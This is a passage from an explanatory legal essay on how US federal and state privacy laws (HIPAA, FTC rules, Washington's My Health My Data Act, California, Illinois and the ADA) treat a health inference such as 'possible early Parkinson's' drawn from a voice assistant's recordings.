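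HIPAA makes it harder to share the recording itself. A hospital can release patient data freely after removing 18 kinds of identifier, including "voice prints." A voice print could be made from a recording, so a hospital would probably need an expert to certify that the risk of identification was very small before giving recordings to a model developer.

HIPAA normally doesn't apply when the man asks the assistant about the pharmacy, because the assistant's maker is not a care provider or an insurer and isn't working for one. This is true even if the assistant uses the same model as the hospital. If the hospital hired the maker to answer patients' calls, HIPAA would cover only those calls.

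### The Federal Trade Commission

The *Health Breach Notification Rule* of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, covers some of the companies that HIPAA leaves out. The rule dates from 2009, and the FTC expanded it in 2024. It applies to companies that offer "personal health records", which are electronic records of identifiable health information that can draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual's use. The FTC counts "emergent" health data, which a company infers from other data such as location or purchases, as health information.

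A phone assistant can usually read its user's calendar and location, so it could easily draw on several sources. For the rule to apply, its maker must also offer something that relates "more than tangentially" to health. The FTC gives the example of a general retailer whose app records purchases of pregnancy tests. The rule doesn't cover the retailer, even though these records may reveal a pregnancy. A general assistant that once remarks on a tremor is much like that retailer. An assistant whose maker promotes a feature for tracking mood from the voice is closer to a depression management app that can connect to a sleep monitor, which the FTC gives as an example of a covered product.

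A covered company must notify the people affected and the FTC after a breach, and sometimes the media. Disclosing data without permission counts as a breach, even without a hack. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid $1.5 million to settle allegations that it had sent users' prescriptions and health conditions to companies such as Facebook and Google. The FTC also treats some unauthorised uses inside a company as breaches, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope*. The maker of a mood tracker might therefore have to notify users if it started using their scores to choose advertisements, though the rule would not stop it from producing the scores.

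Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who now chairs the FTC, voted against the 2024 rule, which passed 3 to 2 according to BakerHostetler's *FTC Vastly Expands Reach of the Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). In September 2026 the agency withdrew an older policy statement about health apps. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026) gives as one reason that the 2024 rule had superseded the statement. CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the rule still covers health apps.

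The FTC also enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Privacy Security Academy, 2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim or omits a fact in a way that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. In July 2026 the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it had promised privacy while sharing customers' health information with Meta and Snap. Hims disputes the claims. The maker of an assistant would be open to a similar allegation if it promised never to analyse voices for illness and then did so.

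### The FTC's case on inferred health data

The FTC has more difficulty acting against a company that makes no promises. Its most relevant case concerned Gravy Analytics, a data broker that bought the locations of about a billion mobile devices and sorted their owners into more than 1,100 marketing groups. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, the company identified the phones of people at breast cancer events for one customer. One count alleged that selling such inferences was unfair, separately from selling the locations. Gravy settled, and the FTC (2025) made the order final in January 2025, so no court ruled on this theory.

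Ferguson dissented from that count. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he compared the company to a private investigator who watches someone enter a hospital and concludes that the person is ill. In his view, Section 5 requires consent to collect and sell some data but doesn't limit the conclusions a company draws from data it obtained lawfully.

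This seems to allow almost any inference from a voice, but Ferguson also wrote that selling such categories is unlawful if the company collected the data "without consent for such use", and that conclusions need the same consent as the data behind them. The man spoke to the assistant to find out when the pharmacy closes. If the maker scored the recording for Parkinson's disease and sold the result, the FTC could pursue the maker without reviving the theory that Ferguson rejected. It could also argue that failing to disclose the scoring was misleading. Both arguments are untested for voices and would be much weaker if the maker had clearly disclosed the analysis.

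### Washington's definition

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to cover the companies that HIPAA leaves out. The Act protects "consumer health data", which it defines as personal information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health status. Its examples include diagnoses, symptoms, bodily functions and biometric data. They also include information that a company derives from non-health information and processes to associate a person with any of these, such as "inferred, or emergent data by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

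If the assistant's maker stores "possible early Parkinson's" in the man's profile, the label almost certainly falls within this definition. The maker could argue that a wrong label doesn't "identify" his health status, but that reading would leave the clause on inferred data with little effect, since a company rarely knows which of its inferences are right. A change in the assistant's tone fits the definition less clearly. The clause covers information that a company processes in order to connect a person with a health condition, and the company isn't trying to do that when a slow voice accidentally affects an answer.

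A voice recording may count as health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act even if nobody analyses it for illness. The Act treats biometric data as health data, and its examples of biometric data include voice recordings "from which an identifier template can be extracted". The technology trade group CCIA (2023) points out that this definition is broader than the one in the state's older biometric law. The Act exempts publicly available information, but the exemption doesn't cover biometric data that a business collected without consent. A developer that trains a speech model on public recordings of Washington residents therefore can't assume that those recordings are exempt.

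### Consent in Washington

A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person requested. "Collect" includes "infer" and "derive", so the maker needs one of these grounds to produce the label as well as to store it.

The maker doesn't need consent to transcribe a question about whether the pharmacy has levodopa, because it can't answer without the words. Article 9 of the GDPR is stricter on this point because it has no general exception for requested services. Answering the man's question doesn't require checking him for Parkinson's disease, so the maker would need his consent for that. If he asked "do I sound ill?", he would have requested the inference himself. If his wife spoke in the background, the Act's exception wouldn't cover her data, because it depends on whether the person the data concern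 made the request.

Consent must be a clear affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. The company must state what it collects, how it will use the data and who will receive them. It generally needs separate consent to share the label with another company, and it needs a signed authorisation to sell it, which names the buyer and expires after a year. The man can have the company delete the label, including from backups, and the company must tell everyone who received it to delete it too.

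A screening feature would need consent from far more people than it flags. If very few of 100,000 Washington users had Parkinson's, a detector with 80% specificity would flag about 20,000 users. But the software would have to analyse all 100,000 voices, and "no sign of Parkinson's" is also a statement about someone's health.

### Suing under the Washington Act

A violation of Washington's My Health My Data Act counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both individuals and the attorney general can sue. Connecticut and Nevada have similar health data laws without a private right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025). New York's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in December 2025.

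Private plaintiffs must still show that the violation injured their business or property, which is a serious obstacle when the harm is that a company inferred someone's illness. The penalties of up to $7,500 per violation mentioned in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington's My Health My Data Privacy Law* are civil penalties that the state seeks. A private plaintiff recovers actual damages, which a court can triple up to a limit of $25,000.

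The first suit under the Act, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, reached a federal court in Seattle in February 2025. Cassaundra Maxwell alleges that Amazon's advertising software, which thousands of developers have put in their apps, collected users' locations without their knowledge. Washington State Standard's *Lawsuit Against Amazon Provides First Test of WA's Health Data Privacy Law* reports that she also relies on federal wiretapping and computer crime laws. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit doubted that the data met the Act's definition, because the complaint didn't allege that Amazon had identified visits to places such as clinics. A label like "possible early Parkinson's" would support a stronger claim because it names the illness.

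Maxwell wants to represent users across the country. This may be possible because the Act protects anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and "collect" includes any kind of processing. If the assistant's maker analysed voices in a Washington data centre, a user in another state could argue that the Act protected him.

Older laws have had mixed results. In October 2026 the Washington Supreme Court held that the state's privacy act, a separate statute, did not bar a children's hospital from using Meta's tracking software on its public website (Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*). The same month, a federal judge in California said he would approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared health data with Google (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

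### California and newer state laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses, counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends or predispositions. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company must disclose such inferences to people who ask for their data, even if the company generated them itself. The act classifies information that a company collects and analyses about a person's health as "sensitive personal information".

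California's privacy law doesn't usually require consent before the inference, but people can tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information. That right doesn't cover information the company collects without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them, so an unplanned remark would probably fall outside it. People can sue under this law only over certain data breaches. A separate medical confidentiality law covers "inferred or diagnosed" mental health information held by apps that market themselves as mental health services. It would cover a depression screening app but not a Parkinson's label or a general assistant.

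Indiana's, Kentucky's and Rhode Island's general privacy laws took effect on 1 January 2026. Maryland's has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026. Small differences in wording decide whether each covers the label:

| State | Does the law cover an assistant's "possible early Parkinson's"? | What must the company do first? | Can the person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Yes | Get consent, unless the user requested the inference | Yes, with injury to business or property |
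| California | Yes | Give notice and a way to limit use | Only over some data breaches |
| Maryland | Yes, if the company uses the data to identify health status | Show that the inference is strictly necessary for a requested service | No |
| Rhode Island | Probably, as a health condition | Get consent | No |
| Kentucky | Doubtful, because the law refers to a "diagnosis" | Get consent if it counts | No |
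| Indiana | Almost certainly not, because a care provider must have made the diagnosis | Nothing specific to health data | No |

Indiana's wording protects a neurologist's conclusion and leaves out a machine's guess, although an insurer or advertiser could use either.

### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars licensed therapists from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states" in therapy. Therapists may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it, but the ban on detection has no such exception. A therapist who ran a depression detector during video sessions would break the law even if the client agreed and the therapist checked every score. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

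The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, since its workplace ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical reasons. The Illinois ban's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist could apparently use a tool that a psychologist couldn't. The ban also wouldn't stop a therapist's software from flagging Parkinson's, which isn't a mental state, although depression and Parkinson's can both make a voice quiet and flat.

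The Act also bars companies from offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it defines therapy to include diagnosing mental health conditions. A product advertised as diagnosing depression from a voice might count as offering therapy, though an assistant that says "you sound depressed" once probably would not. The state's biometric law could also apply to any of these tools that collect voiceprints.

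### Employers

Most consumer privacy laws, including Washington's, exclude people acting as employees, but California's covers them. The main federal limit on employers is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which applies to those with at least 15 employees. Under it, an employer can't require a current employee to have a medical examination, or ask whether the employee has a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

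A voice test could count as a medical examination even if the employer calls it something else. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company gave employees who wanted promotion a personality test that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it was interested only in personality traits, but a federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination, partly because it was designed in a way that could reveal mental illness. Software built to detect Parkinson's should count for the same reason. A general audio model that transcribes calls isn't designed to detect illness, so the argument would depend on what the employer asked it to do.

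### One inference, four holders

Suppose that the same audio model produces the same words, "possible early Parkinson's", about the same man in four settings.

| Who holds the inference | Main protection | Did the holder need his permission? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His clinic | HIPAA | No, if the clinic used it for treatment | Federal health department |
| A consumer assistant in Washington | My Health My Data Act | Yes, unless he asked for the inference | State attorney general, or the man himself |
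| The same assistant in a state with no such law | FTC's ban on deception and unfairness | Not by a clear rule | FTC, and usually the state's attorney general |
| His employer | ADA | Permission isn't the main test; the check must be necessary for the job | Federal employment regulator, or the man himself |

The clinic has the most freedom to make the inference, but it is also the most likely to do something useful with it, such as referring the patient to a neurologist. Its confidentiality duties still apply once the inference is in his medical record, though it can send the inference to his insurer as part of a claim. If he downloads the record into an ordinary health app, HIPAA no longer protects the app's copy.

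If a man in Washington asked a voice assistant when the pharmacy closes, its maker would have to tell him before checking his voice for disease. He could refuse the check and still get his answer. In a state without a health privacy law, the maker could rely on a vague privacy policy to keep a health label inferred from his voice, and he would depend on the FTC deciding to act. He might never learn that the label existed, because no general federal law lets him ask for it.

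The employer faces the most direct limit on acting on the label. If it ran software on recorded customer calls and moved him to a worse job because of the result, he could challenge both the test and the decision. The ADA protects people whom an employer treats as having an impairment, so he would have a claim even if he didn't have Parkinson's, as most people flagged this way would not. If the employer bought the label from the assistant's maker instead of testing him, the limits on medical examinations might not apply, but the ban on discrimination still would. His main difficulty would be proving why the employer moved him, since an employer is unlikely to write down that a voice score influenced its decision.

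### Whether broad definitions can work

Industry groups argue that definitions like these turn ordinary businesses into health companies. When the FTC proposed its 2024 rule, trade associations warned that it would cover sellers of tennis shoes, shampoo and vitamins, and that people would get so many breach notices that they would learn to ignore them. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, shared the concern about notices. Ferguson objected more broadly in the Gravy case, arguing that any list of sensitive traits will be arbitrary or political, since people disagree about what is private. The FTC's list included attending a political protest, which is a public act, but left out gun ownership.

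The FTC replied that a shoe seller is not in the business of offering health records, and that companies can avoid sending notices by avoiding breaches. Washington's attorney general similarly says in guidance on the state's Act that a retailer doesn't handle consumer health data by merely recording purchases of toiletries, but does if it uses purchases to predict whether a customer is pregnant. This makes the rule on inferences fairly workable, because a company knows when it has built a pregnancy score or a Parkinson's detector. Ferguson is right that sensitivity is hard to define in general, but few people would dispute that a suspected neurological disease is sensitive.

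The reply works less well for voice recordings, because the attorney general's distinction depends on what a company does with the data, while Washington's definition of biometric data depends on what someone could extract from them. Software can extract an identifier from most clear recordings of speech, so a voicemail service could be holding health data without ever analysing a voice. The exception for requested services removes much of this burden by letting the service store a message without consent in order to deliver it. The service would need consent to keep the message for training a speech model. The broad definition is useful here, because the trained model might later be able to infer illnesses that the developer never asked about.
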